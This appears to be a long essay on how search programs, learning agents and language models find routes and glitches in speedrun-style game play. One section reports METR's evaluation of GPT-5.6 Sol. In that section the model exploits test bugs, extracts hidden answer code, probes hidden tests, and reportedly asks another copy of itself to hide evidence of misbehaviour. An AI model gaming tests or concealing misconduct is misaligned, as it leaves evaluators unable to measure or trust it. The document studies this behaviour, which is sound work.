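The racing game *TrackMania Nations Forever* suits both methods. Its replay files contain only inputs and always play back identically, according to the TASVideos thread *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable*. The tool TMInterface adds savestates and lets the game run much faster than normal.

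TMInterface also includes a search program. SaiMoen, in *Understanding Bruteforce Intuitively*, calculates that trying every steering position over four ticks (0.04 seconds) would take more than 9 billion years at a thousand attempts a second. The program therefore starts with a run that a person drove, makes random changes to it, and keeps any version that does better on a measure the person chose. It usually works on no more than six seconds at a time, since a small early change alters everything after it.

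This program can exploit a badly chosen measure as readily as any learning agent. In SaiMoen's example, a player wants to leave a sharp turn as fast as possible but sets the program to check speed throughout the turn, so it may improve the speed before the turn instead. If the goal is to reach a checkpoint sooner, the program may choose a tight line that loses all the car's speed. The consequences are small because each search covers a few seconds and the player can check the result, change the settings and run it again.

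Several people have trained learning agents on the *TrackMania* games, and Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I* covers their history up to early 2024. The strongest agent by then, from the Linesight project, received a small grey image of the screen and earned reward for the distance it covered along a reference line. After 80 hours of training at nine times normal speed, it finished the well-known track ESL-Hockolicious in 54.06 seconds, which would have tied for 20th place among all human runs without shortcuts. Linesight's developers claim in their documentation that the agent has since beaten ten of twelve world records in the official campaign, and they class all its runs as tool-assisted.

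Most of this seems to be better driving on known routes, but there may be an important exception. The blog post *AI - The Death of Human Discovery In Speedrunning?* reports, from a Linesight video, that the agent found a faster route on the track A02 and beat a six-year-old record. If the account is right, thousands of players had missed this route, which the post doesn't describe.

Another creator, Yosh, had the opposite experience. *TrackMania* players use a trick called a neo-slide to keep their momentum round tight corners at low speed. His agent had almost certainly done one by accident during hundreds of hours of driving, but a poor neo-slide is slower than none, so it wasn't rewarded for repeating the trick. Yosh added a large reward for neo-slides, and The Autopian describes the agent snaking down the straights to collect as much reward as it could. Once the agent had mastered the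 trick, Yosh removed the reward, and the agent gradually stopped sliding where that didn't help.

Yosh called the finished agent unbeatable, but players quickly found shortcuts on all three maps he had trained it on, which had no checkpoints to keep drivers on the road. On the simplest map, the professional commentator Wirtual needed more than ten hours to beat the agent's time of 29.00 seconds without a shortcut, and he beat it by only 0.02 seconds.

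Yosh later combined the two methods on A01, the game's first track. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania's untouchable record* gives the times:

| Method | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Best human run when Yosh began | 23.79 |
| Learning agent alone | 23.75 |
| Agent with a program that sets the ideal drift angle | 23.72 |
| Agent trained on each section separately, with help from brute force | 23.64 |

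The agent needed the drift program because it could change its inputs only 20 times a second, while the game updates 100 times a second. The brute-force search found a slightly misaligned seam in the road, which can bounce the car into the downhill jump early and at high speed. Dexerto later calls this "the AI's discovery", although its own account credits the search. Dexerto also doesn't say how much of the time gained came from the seam and how much from training each section separately.

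The A01 results come from a single track, but they fit the differences in reach. The learning agent got within a few hundredths of a second of the record by driving well everywhere, and a search that could change individual ticks found a bump the agent had missed. Long-range ideas still came mostly from people. PC Gamer's *Players demolish Trackmania's 'impossible' skip and fly over the finish line* describes a skip that players theorised about for more than a decade before anyone managed it. SaiMoen advises TAS makers to plan their own routes because learning agents are hard to set up and slow to train. The A02 report suggests this advice may not hold for much longer.

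### Language models that cheat on their tests

Developers now train language models to carry out long programming tasks, and a test of such a model, like a game, is a program with rules and a score. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tests include over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

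METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counts as cheating any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

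| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

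A TASVideos judge would normally count an exploit as a success, since the point of the run is to finish fast using only the controller. METR wants to know how well the model can program, but a copied answer, like the lagoon exploit, earns a score without requiring the ability that the score was supposed to measure.

But GPT-5.6 Sol could find exploits that the Atari agents almost certainly could not. In some tasks, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. Such exploits help only later, and a program typing at random would have essentially no chance of finding them. The model can draw on what it has learned about how software and tests work, much as Kehne drew on his knowledge of how *Super Mario 64* stores positions. It can therefore find some of the kinds of exploits a speedrunner could, but its objective may differ from what its testers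 want.

### Do these agents know that they are exploiting a flaw?

To recognise an exploit as one, an agent would need some information about what people wanted and would have to recognise that it was doing something else. The CoastRunners agent was trained to maximise a score that didn't represent the race, so circling in the lagoon counted as good play. The *Q\*bert* network jumped apparently at random and failed to trigger the bug in most games, which also gives no sign that it recognised the bug as one.

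The hide-and-seek agents look more deliberate, but they probably did not understand box surfing as a mistake in the physics. Their skill at building seems to have been closely tied to the original game. Baker and colleagues gave trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three of them, the agents learned faster and did better than agents starting from scratch. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly and did no better in the end, even though they had built shelters in millions of rounds.

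The case is stronger for language models, because their instructions can tell them what the tester wants. METR could also read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the text the model produces before it acts or answers, and reports substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. This is more telling, because hiding something makes most sense if the model has some representation of what people would object to.

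This evidence has limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model tried to cover its tracks during METR's tests. In its own summary, METR combines what it saw with what OpenAI told it, and doesn't say that the concealment happened in the tests. A model might also have learned concealment because training rewarded it, without any general grasp of why people object. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the post, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

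METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. An experiment could test whether the model understands that an exploit isn't allowed by keeping the tasks and their loopholes the same and changing only whether the instructions forbid the exploit. If cheating nearly stopped under the stricter wording, many of the original cases were probably misunderstandings. If it continued at the same rate in a model that could correctly state the rule, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation.

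METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI caught and reported the misbehavior. OpenAI also avoids training the model against its chain of thought, which reduces the pressure to hide its intentions there. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of cheating, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

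## How much does a machine search gain from a few human hints?

Some programs fall between the agents in the previous section, which had little more than a reward to follow, and Bobo's script, which needs a person to choose almost everything. Researchers give these programs one modest piece of help, such as a minute of recorded play or a list of what matters in the game, and the programs then search on their own. The results give some idea of how much a hint helps, especially where the researchers also ran the same program without it.

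### A minute of recorded play

Murphy wanted a program that could play NES games without anyone telling it what the numbers in memory mean. A person plays for a short while, and a program called learnfun infers from the recording what counts as progress. A second program, playfun, then searches for inputs that make more of it. The recording for *Super Mario Bros.* lasted about 4,000 frames, or a little over a minute, and stopped soon after Mario reached the second level.

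learnfun assumes that winning means making some values in memory go up. A single byte is often not enough. When Mario moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level number falls from 4 to 1 even though he has made progress. learnfun therefore compares lists of bytes in the way a dictionary orders words. Given a list of addresses, one moment ranks below another if it has the smaller value at the first address where the two differ. If the world comes first in the list and the level second, (1, 4) ranks below (2, 1), as it should.

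The program builds each list, or ordering, like this:

1. Start with an empty list, which ranks all moments equally.
2. Find every address that could go on the end of the list without making the ranking fall at any point in the recording. To qualify, an address must also rise at least once while all the earlier addresses stay the same, which excludes bytes that never change.
3. Add one of these addresses at random, and repeat until there are none left.

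An ordering that never falls during the whole recording can be a poor guide. Murphy shows one that stays flat for long stretches and rises smoothly only between levels, when the game ignores the player and some timers are probably counting. Mario's horizontal position can't come first in such a list if he ever steps back to get round an obstacle. learnfun therefore makes many orderings, some from the whole recording, some from a tenth of it, and some from frames spaced 100 or more apart. It gives each one a weight:

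weight = (rank of the last frame) − (rank of the first frame)

The rank runs from 0 to 1 and shows how high a frame's value stands among all the values the ordering took during the recording. Negative weights become zero.

The program also gets its button presses from the recording, which learnfun cuts into ten-frame chunks called motifs. The NES controller allows 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) ten-frame sequences, but a recording of 4,000 frames contains at most 400 different motifs.

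Murphy describes several earlier versions of the search, which roughly show what each part adds. With only the orderings, the program tried all 256 button combinations on every frame, and Mario at best twitched in place. With the motifs as well, Mario did little better than if the program had played motifs at random. He ran into enemies and couldn't hold the jump button long enough to clear the pipes. The program began to play well when it also kept a set of possible futures, each up to 800 frames long, and judged the next ten frames by where those futures led. The recording was therefore of little use until a person had designed a search that looked several seconds ahead. But there is no run of the final search without the orderings or without the motifs, so the relative value of the two is unknown.

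The final program finished the first level every time and the second level in each of about three attempts, which took it well past the end of the recording. It had limited success in the third level. In one jump, it also used a bug to get Mario to a platform he couldn't otherwise have reached. Mario bounces off one enemy and up into the feet of another, which would normally hurt him. But he has just started to fall when they touch, so the game counts it as a stomp and he bounces again.

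For weeks, Murphy's program had trouble getting Mario past a ledge in the second level that has four coins on it and a dead end beyond. One run used about a thousand hours of processor time and still got stuck there. While writing his paper, Murphy noticed a mistake in his code that gave too much weight to orderings that started high. After he corrected it, Mario collected the coins, jumped down almost at once and finished the level. Murphy had not changed the recording, so the improvement came from making better use of the same hint.

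With the same settings, the program cleared no lines in *Tetris*, perhaps because the game gives a few points for each piece that lands, so stacking pieces quickly looks like progress. Just before it would have lost, it paused the game and never resumed. In *The Karate Kid*, the player has to reduce the opponent's health, but the orderings can represent only values that go up. The program still got further than the recording did. In *Bubble Bobble*, it reached level 5, while the recording ended at the start of level 4.

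### Starting near the end of someone else's run

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the hero collects keys and treasure in an underground maze. To reach the first key, he has to go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Random button presses earn a reward about once every half a million steps.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, gave their agent one recording of a person playing the game. They made it with a tool that let them reverse time and correct mistakes, much as a TAS maker would. The recorded run lasts about 15 minutes and ends with a score of 71,500 points.

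The agent starts near the end of the recording and uses ordinary reinforcement learning until at least 20% of its attempts score as well as the person did from there. The starting point then moves slightly earlier, and the process repeats until the agent can play the whole game from the beginning. The agent doesn't have to copy the recorded inputs.

Salimans and Chen tested the idea on a toy problem, in which an agent walks along a cliff and gets a reward only at the far end. At each of N steps, one action takes it forward and the other sends it over the edge. An agent that acts at random from the start needs about 2ᴺ attempts to succeed, or roughly a million for 20 steps. An agent that starts one step from the end needs about two attempts. It then needs about two more for the step before that, because it already knows the rest, so 20 steps take around 40 attempts. Longer walks also make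 each attempt longer, so the total number of steps grows with N². Their measurements with and without the recording show the same pattern. (OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) gives the growth as linear, which fits the number of attempts.)

The evidence from *Montezuma's Revenge* itself is less direct, because it compares agents that used different algorithms. Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500, which they compare with other researchers' results, including 6,600 for an agent that explored without a demonstration and 41,098 for one that learned from YouTube videos. Training their agent took 128 graphics processors two weeks and about 50 billion frames, which was too much computing to repeat often enough to measure how reliable the method is. OpenAI reports that some runs never succeeded, and that the researchers couldn't find settings that worked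 for the Atari games *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

The agent also discovered that a key reappears, which its teachers hadn't known. This happens a little over four minutes into the video of its play, and the agent uses the key to take a different route from the one in the recording. OpenAI calls this "a flaw in the emulator" in the notes to its code, but Salimans and Chen call it a feature of the game in their paper and say that enough time had passed for the key to come back. Replaying the same inputs on a real Atari console could settle the question.

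### Telling the program which situations are different

The need for a human recording disappears if the program can make a good one itself. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, built a search around an archive of situations already reached. The program repeats four steps:

1. Pick a situation from the archive, usually one that looks promising because the program has seldom visited it.
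2. Load its savestate.
3. Take 100 random actions, with a 95% chance each time of repeating the previous one.
4. Add any new situations to the archive. If a situation is already there, keep the route with the higher score, or the shorter route if the scores are equal.

The result is a list of inputs, much like a TAS. The researchers then train an agent on the best lists, using a version of Salimans and Chen's method, so that it can cope with small disturbances.

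The archive can't hold every state, so the program groups similar states into cells and keeps one state for each. The human hint is a description of what makes two cells different. Without it, the program shrinks the screen to 11 by 8 pixels in a few shades of grey and treats two states as the same if the shrunken pictures match. With the hint, a cell in *Montezuma's Revenge* is defined by the hero's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level, and the rooms where he found the keys he is carrying. A JaffarPlus user makes a similar choice when deciding what goes into the hash.

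The hint also affects which cells the program chooses. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, describe an improved version in which the chance of picking a cell is proportional to

0.1^(L − l) × (1/√(n + 1) + (2 − h)/10 + k)

Here n is the number of times the program has visited the cell while exploring, l is the cell's level, L is the highest level reached so far, and h is the number of neighbouring cells to the left and right that are already in the archive. The value of k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at that location and 0 for the others. The program therefore gives more weight to cells at the edges of the known map and to cells where the hero has more keys. A cell one level behind the furthest gets a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have.

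The two papers allow several comparisons for *Montezuma's Revenge*:

| Average result | Without the hint | With the hint | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score during exploration, 2019 | 57,439 | 148,220 | 2.6 times |
| Rooms found, 2019 | 35 | 238 | 7 times |
| Frames needed to finish level 1, 2019 | 640 million | 57.6 million | 11 times |
| Score of the trained agent, 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 | 15 times |
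| Score of the trained agent, 2020 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 40 times |

The hint appears to improve results by a factor of anywhere from less than 3 to 40, depending on the measure. The agents' scores are the least informative measure because every level after the third is nearly identical, so an agent that learns to finish level 3 can keep collecting points until the time limit. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the limit, one agent often scored more than 40 million. The improvement in score therefore depends heavily on when the game stops.

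The time needed to finish level 1 is a better measure of the gain. On a 22-processor machine, the program took an average of about 54 minutes with the hint and 10.8 hours without it. The real difference is larger, because the 10.8-hour average leaves out the 43% of runs without the hint that never finished the level.

The scores during exploration are misleading for another reason. In 51 of the 57 unhinted runs that finished level 1, the highest-scoring route used a little-known bug called the treasure room curse. After a certain sequence of actions, the hero can stay in the last room of the level indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training an agent. The hinted runs spent less time on the bug because the program gave priority to cells on the highest level reached. That priority could also have made the program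 neglect a glitch that was useful for finishing the game but started with returning to an earlier level.

In *Pitfall*, 32 treasures are spread over 255 rooms, and many actions cost points. Without a hint, the 2019 program visited about 22 rooms and found no treasure. When given the room number and the hero's position, it visited all 255 rooms, and the trained agent scored 59,494. Ecoffet and colleagues think the tiny pictures failed because many rooms look almost the same but call for different actions. With more shades of grey in the pictures, the program reached up to 30 rooms before it ran out of memory.

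The 2020 version automatically adjusts the size and detail of its pictures so that recent frames spread evenly over a manageable number of cells. With no information specific to *Pitfall*, the trained agent scored 6,954, slightly more than the average human score of 6,463. The automatic adjustment replaced part of what the hint had provided, but an agent trained with the hint scored 102,571, not far from the maximum of 112,000.

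Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version without savestates, which has to play its way back to a cell before exploring from it:

| Game | Savestates, no hint | Savestates and hint | Hint, no savestates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 97,728 |
| *Pitfall* | 6,954 | 102,571 | 20,093 |

In both games, the hint without savestates did better than savestates without the hint, but the two together did far better than either. The version without savestates, in the last column, also learns a policy during the search and uses it to explore, so its scores don't isolate the effect of removing savestates. Those scores were still rising when training stopped.

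### An extra line of code for a fuzzer

Software testers who use fuzzing face a similar problem. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, keeps an altered input if it makes the software run code that earlier inputs did not reach. This works badly for a platform game, because the game runs much the same code whether Mario is at the start of a level or near the end. AFL may therefore fail to distinguish an input that takes him further from one that leaves him where he was.

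In *IJON*, Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2020) let a person add an annotation, usually a single line, to the source code of the software being tested. The project's code page, *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, lists the available functions. One of them, `ijon_map_set`, can make the fuzzer treat a new value of a variable as new code. If the tester passes it Mario's horizontal position in blocks, each block further along the level counts as a discovery. Another, `ijon_strdist`, compares two pieces of text, so the fuzzer can detect when it is getting closer to a password.

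Aschermann and colleagues plot every path that AFL found, with and without IJON, in level 3-4 of *Super Mario Bros.*, where Mario has to get past Bowser. According to the code page, a fuzzer with an annotation can play and solve the game. The plot covers only one level, so it can't show how large the gain is across the whole game. The method also requires the source code, which speedrunners rarely have for a commercial game.

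An IJON annotation and Go-Explore's description of a cell both specify which differences are worth keeping, but not how to make progress. Researchers have since built fuzzers that look for the informative variables automatically, either by recording how values change during an initial run or by having AI agents read the source code.

Antithesis, a company that sells automated software testing, reports that its fuzzer learned to clip through walls in *Super Mario Bros.* and reached the Minus World, a famous glitched level. The company then ran the fuzzer with the same settings on much harder fan-made levels. The fuzzer played fairly well and found a bug but got stuck at the end. This is a company's description of its own product, but it suggests that the same settings can work on levels that nobody had in mind when choosing those settings.

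The Minus World also shows how a reasonable hint can mislead a search. Murphy explains that it is actually World 36-1. The glitch leaves the number 36 where the world number should be, and the game has no symbol for that digit, so the screen shows "-1". A program that treated a higher world number as progress would rate the Minus World above every real world in the game. But on the NES the level repeats forever, so reaching it doesn't help a speedrunner finish the game.

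### What these results can't separate

Scores from different systems are hard to compare, even on the same game. Salimans and Chen's agent, which used a human recording, scored 74,500 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the 2019 version of Go-Explore scored 43,763 without a hint. But Salimans and Chen got their score with very little randomness in the agent's actions. When they made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the average fell to 10,000. Ecoffet and colleagues tested their agents under disturbances of this kind, so the unhinted Go-Explore agent probably did better under comparable conditions.

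A recording's score is also a poor measure of its value as a hint. The human recording scored 71,500 but never finished level 3. The recordings that Go-Explore made with its hint, which the researchers cut off at the end of level 3, scored between 35,200 and 51,900. They were much better for training because they showed how to finish level 3, the last level that differs from the others. Ecoffet and colleagues think this explains why their agents did so much better, but they also trained each agent on ten recordings instead of one. In their tests without a hint, only 40% of training runs with a single recording worked, compared with all five runs that used ten.

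A hint that helps one search program can also be worthless to another. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues gave the same description of cells to Go-Explore and to an ordinary learning agent that earned extra reward for visiting rare cells. Go-Explore found successful sequences within 20 million frames, while the other agent had found none after 2 billion, apparently because it never learned to grasp the object reliably. Another program might therefore gain much less than Go-Explore did from the same information in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

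The hints also came from people who already knew what mattered. The researchers included keys in the description of *Montezuma's Revenge* because they knew that keys open doors. In an unfamiliar game, someone would first have to learn what matters, and might include the wrong things. Even a sensible hint doesn't always help in another game. Ecoffet and colleagues found that a preference for cells with unexplored neighbours helped greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge* but hardly at all in *Pitfall*.

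The length of a hint doesn't reflect most of the human effort behind it. Murphy recorded about a minute of *Super Mario Bros.*, but he spent around six weekends trying to get the program past one part of the second level. It takes seconds to write down that the room number matters, but Ecoffet and colleagues also had to write code that worked out the room and the hero's position from the screen image. A TAS maker who can read the game's memory could skip that step once someone has found the right addresses.

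Speedrunners would also want to know how much a hint shortens the finished run, but Murphy rewarded rising values in memory, and the *Montezuma's Revenge* agents collected points. When Go-Explore finds two routes to a cell, it keeps the one with the higher score, or the shorter one if the scores are equal. To use it for a speedrun, a person would have to change this rule as well as describe the cells.

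## Can a language model supply the hypotheses and objectives?

Go-Explore and IJON knew only what a person had written into them. A language model has read a great deal about games, so it might do some of the person's work itself. Speedrunners who use search programs do four jobs that a model could try to take over:

- writing the objective, as eien86 did when he added value for pellets to his *Pac-Man* reward
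- choosing subgoals, such as the treasures and the boots on the *Captain Comic* map
- judging whether a result is useful, as Kehne did when he saw what a squish cancel could do in a different stage
- proposing a glitch worth testing, such as the wall jump

The evidence is strongest for writing objectives and weakest for proposing glitches.

### Writing a heuristic that beats the hand-made ones

Planning software works out sequences of actions for tasks like deliveries and robot control. It usually relies on a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. The *Mario* program that used the right edge of the screen as its goal had a simple heuristic. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models write heuristics in C++ and improved them by evolution.

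A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with its conditions, effects and cost. The planner in this study always continues from the state with the lowest estimated cost of reaching the goal. Researchers have spent decades designing heuristics that make this estimate for any task of this kind. A well-known one, FF, solves an easier version of the task in which actions never undo anything, and uses the cost of that solution as its estimate.

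The evolution repeats four steps:

1. Pick an existing heuristic and ask one of three language models to rewrite its code.
2. Compile the result. If that fails, show a model the error message and let it try a repair, up to four times.
3. Run the planner with the new heuristic on 100 training problems, ten from each of ten domains, or families of similar problems.
4. Store the heuristic in the archive if it beats the one already in its place.

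The archive is a 4-by-4 grid. One axis measures how few states the planner evaluates, and the other measures how many it evaluates per second. Each square keeps only its highest-scoring heuristic, so slow, well-informed heuristics and fast, crude ones don't replace each other. Gestrin and Seipp ran three of these grids side by side and occasionally copied the best programs between them. The method, called MAP-Elites, resembles Go-Explore's archive of cells, but it stores programs instead of game states.

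A heuristic's score is its average over the training problems, where each problem contributes

0.25 × (1 if solved, otherwise 0) + 0.75 × (speed score)

The speed score is 1 for a solution within a second and 0 for no solution. In between, it falls with the logarithm of the time taken, up to a time limit of at least 30 seconds. With a 30-second limit, solving a problem in 5 seconds earns about 0.65, and solving it at the last moment earns 0.25. Counting solved problems alone would guide evolution poorly, because a heuristic often has to improve a lot before it solves one more.

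Gestrin and Seipp then tested the evolved heuristics on 720 tasks from eight domains that were not in the training set. The best one solved 368 tasks, compared with 352 for the best of 19 hand-made heuristics and 350 for FF. Each evolutionary run cost an average of $16 to $33 in model fees, depending on how much reasoning the models did.

The lead of 16 tasks may be partly luck, since Gestrin and Seipp made 18 runs and chose which heuristics to highlight mostly by their test results. The winner also turned out to be a version of FF with two added penalties and a faster way to reset its data. It evolved from a "blind" heuristic, which gives the planner no guidance, and nobody showed the models FF, so Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised it. They think two other evolved heuristics they highlight are new. These solved 333 and 306 tasks, fewer than FF, although the second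 was often very fast on the tasks it solved.

A TAS maker would have to change the scoring, which rewards finding any plan quickly, regardless of its length. The larger difference is that a planning task lists everything each action can do, so a planner can't find a glitch outside that list. Emulated games have no such list, and their glitches come from effects that nobody wrote down.

### Choosing subgoals

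The most useful hint humans gave Go-Explore was which situations were worth keeping. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) instead uses GPT-4 to decide which new states are interesting enough to store. GPT-4 also picks the most promising state from the stored list and chooses actions from there.

Lu and colleagues replaced each decision in turn with a simple rule and measured how often the program succeeded. In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers. The BabyAI task is to put one object next to another in a small grid of rooms, and the Cooking Game is a text adventure.

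| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 makes all three decisions | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of stored state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state stored | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| None of the three decisions | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| Go-Explore, choosing states by number of visits | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Picking a state to return to is the closest of these decisions to choosing a subgoal. Having the model make that choice clearly helped in BabyAI, but choosing actions at random lowered performance far more than choosing the state at random. Each figure for BabyAI and the Cooking Game comes from only 25 attempts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

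The last row doesn't show that a model's judgement beats a person's hint, because this version of Go-Explore had no description of keys or rooms. In BabyAI, it also had only 250 steps, while Go-Explore normally takes millions. The model is most valuable when steps are scarce, because it rarely wastes them on absurd actions. An emulator that runs thousands of frames a second can try many steps quickly, while every question to a model takes time and costs money.

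Later systems let models set the goals themselves. *PokéAI* (2025) plays the role-playing game *Pokémon Red* with three agents, one to plan, one to play and one to check whether each goal has been met. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that gives better evidence, because all the entrants were timed on the same part of the same game.

### A speedrunning competition for AI agents

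In the speedrunning track of the PokéAgent Challenge, held for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, teams had to play *Pokémon Emerald* from the start until they beat the first gym leader. The organisers divided this stretch into 15 milestones. The game kept running while an agent was thinking, so slow reasoning made the run longer. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, 6 reached the end.

| Player | Time |
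|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winner | 40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, second | 1:14:43 |
| Average human players | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys, third | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest, fifth | 2:04:29 |
| Organisers' own agent, with Gemini 3 Flash | About 2 hours 24 minutes |

In the winning entry, by Junik Bae, a language model broke the game into a sequence of subgoals and wrote an objective for each one, a short program that checked whether the agent had reached it. The model also wrote a script to play each part. When a script failed, the model read a summary of what had happened and rewrote either the script or the subgoal.

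Bae then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by reinforcement learning. At first, the script took over on a tenth of the moves, and its share gradually fell to zero. The finished networks acted faster than the scripts. They also found shorter routes, skipped unnecessary battles and got through menus more quickly, none of which was written into the scripts.

This is good evidence that a model can supply workable subgoals and tests for them. No version of the entry used subgoals written by a person, so nobody knows whether the model's were better or worse than a person's would have been. *Pokémon Emerald* also makes the job easier, because the story leads the player from place to place and the organisers had already published the milestones.

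The other teams wrote much more of the guidance themselves. Anthony Sistilli, who entered as Anthonys, divided the game into seven phases and wrote separate instructions for each. He also added a pathfinding program and fixed button sequences for getting out of trouble in battles. Deepest gave its model a guidebook with advice such as which Pokémon to choose first, plus pictures of buildings that are hard to recognise. The Hamburg team used no language model and rewarded a learning agent for milestones, new places, money and healing, among other things.

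The Hamburg team also tried penalising the agent for each step, which is equivalent to a speedrunner's objective of finishing in the fewest steps. Every negative reward they tested made the agent fall back on safe behaviour and stop progressing. An objective can therefore describe the goal exactly and still be a poor one to train on, whether a person or a model writes it.

Karten and colleagues call the software around a model a harness. It handles tasks such as reading the screen, remembering past events, planning and pressing buttons. Without one, the leading models of the time made almost no progress. The competition's page, PokéAgent Challenge (2025), promised entrants starter code with a basic agent, so even teams that wrote little code had part of a harness. General-purpose coding tools such as Claude Code also did badly as harnesses, often because the agent misjudged its progress.

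These results are for models from 2025. Karten and colleagues report that by early 2026, newer models had finished several *Pokémon* games, though with harnesses that paused the game between moves.

### Judging whether a result is useful

If a model wrongly marks a task as complete, it will move on too early. The organisers' agent for *Pokémon Emerald* uses a separate verification agent to guard against this. Bae's entry uses code instead, which checks consistently but can apply a test that is too lenient, as Bobo's first threshold for a wall jump was. The model had no control over the competition's clock and final milestone, so they would have exposed any such mistake.

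A model can also judge which discoveries to keep. When Lu and colleagues stored every state in BabyAI instead of letting GPT-4 choose, the archive grew to about eight times its normal size and the success rate fell from 84% to 64%, so GPT-4 had been discarding mostly the right states. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model could also recognise lucky finds that nobody anticipated, but they measured only whether the program completed tasks that people had set.

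Speedrunners need that broader kind of judgement. A model could read a log of the attempts that a program like JaffarPlus discards and list the odd ones. One test would be to hide a known glitch among thousands of ordinary failures from one level and ask the model where else in the game the glitch might save time.

### How fast do language models play?

Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, in *SpeedrunBench*, a project of the company Patronus AI, set out to measure how quickly language models can finish a game. The benchmark has ten games, including *Super Mario Bros.*, *Pokémon*, *Mario Kart 64* and several open-source titles, and three ways to play them:

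- In the online setting, the agent sees the screen and chooses the next action or short series of actions.
- In the offline setting with a seed, the agent receives a complete list of inputs, edits it, learns when the new list reaches the goal, and tries again.
- In the offline setting without a seed, the agent has to write the list from nothing.

The offline settings closely resemble making a TAS. The agent doesn't see the screen. In the standard test, it gets 200 turns and keeps its fastest list.

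Online, three models reached the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, so the best model took about four times as long. The human record comes from a "glitchless" run, so matching it wouldn't show any skill with glitches.

The offline results for the first level of *SuperTux*, an open-source platform game, depend heavily on the seed. Given a run of 9,498 frames as a seed, the best of the eleven models cut it to 8,412. Without a seed, three models never finished the level, but the other eight took between 1,844 and 2,405 frames. Fujinuma and colleagues think the seeded agents made small changes to a slow route instead of looking for a better one. Similarly, Gestrin and Seipp's best heuristics evolved from the blind heuristic, not from FF. eien86 deliberately accepted this limitation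 when he made his program follow an old *Metroid* run, but that run was already very fast.

More test runs also helped. When agents could try up to 200 lists per turn, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 came close to the human record of 37.6 seconds on the first level of *Super Mario Land*. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that the number of tries affects the result more than the choice of model. This suggests that much of the improvement came from trial and error, which search scripts already do with far less computation.

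GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to improve a full tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.*, and saved 3 frames out of 18,834 in 200 turns. The game moves between levels only every 21 frames, so a saving this small probably came from the last level. In another test, an agent combined two fast runs into one that was 26 frames shorter than the faster of the two, which is consistent with saving one 21-frame step plus 5 frames at the end.

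Fujinuma and colleagues describe the 18,834-frame run as near-optimal, but Bisqwit made it in 2003 and TASVideos has since marked it as obsolete. The current record, from 2023, lasts roughly 17,700 frames. The two counts may start and stop at different points, but the older run could almost certainly have been shortened by much more than 3 frames. The model made small improvements to the run it was given and missed the tricks that players have discovered since.

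### Has a model proposed a new glitch?

Fujinuma and colleagues list discovery among the abilities their benchmark measures, but they don't report any agent finding a glitch. The winning *Pokémon Emerald* entry saved time with better routes and menus, neither of which requires a glitch. These experiments provide no example of an agent using a glitch it hadn't read about.

They also weren't especially good tests of glitch-finding. Agents in the offline settings found out when they had reached the goal, but speedrunners often learn most from an attempt that fails in an odd way. An agent that can't see the screen would have to notice oddities in the game's memory. Kehne found parallel universes by reading a game's code, which these agents didn't do.

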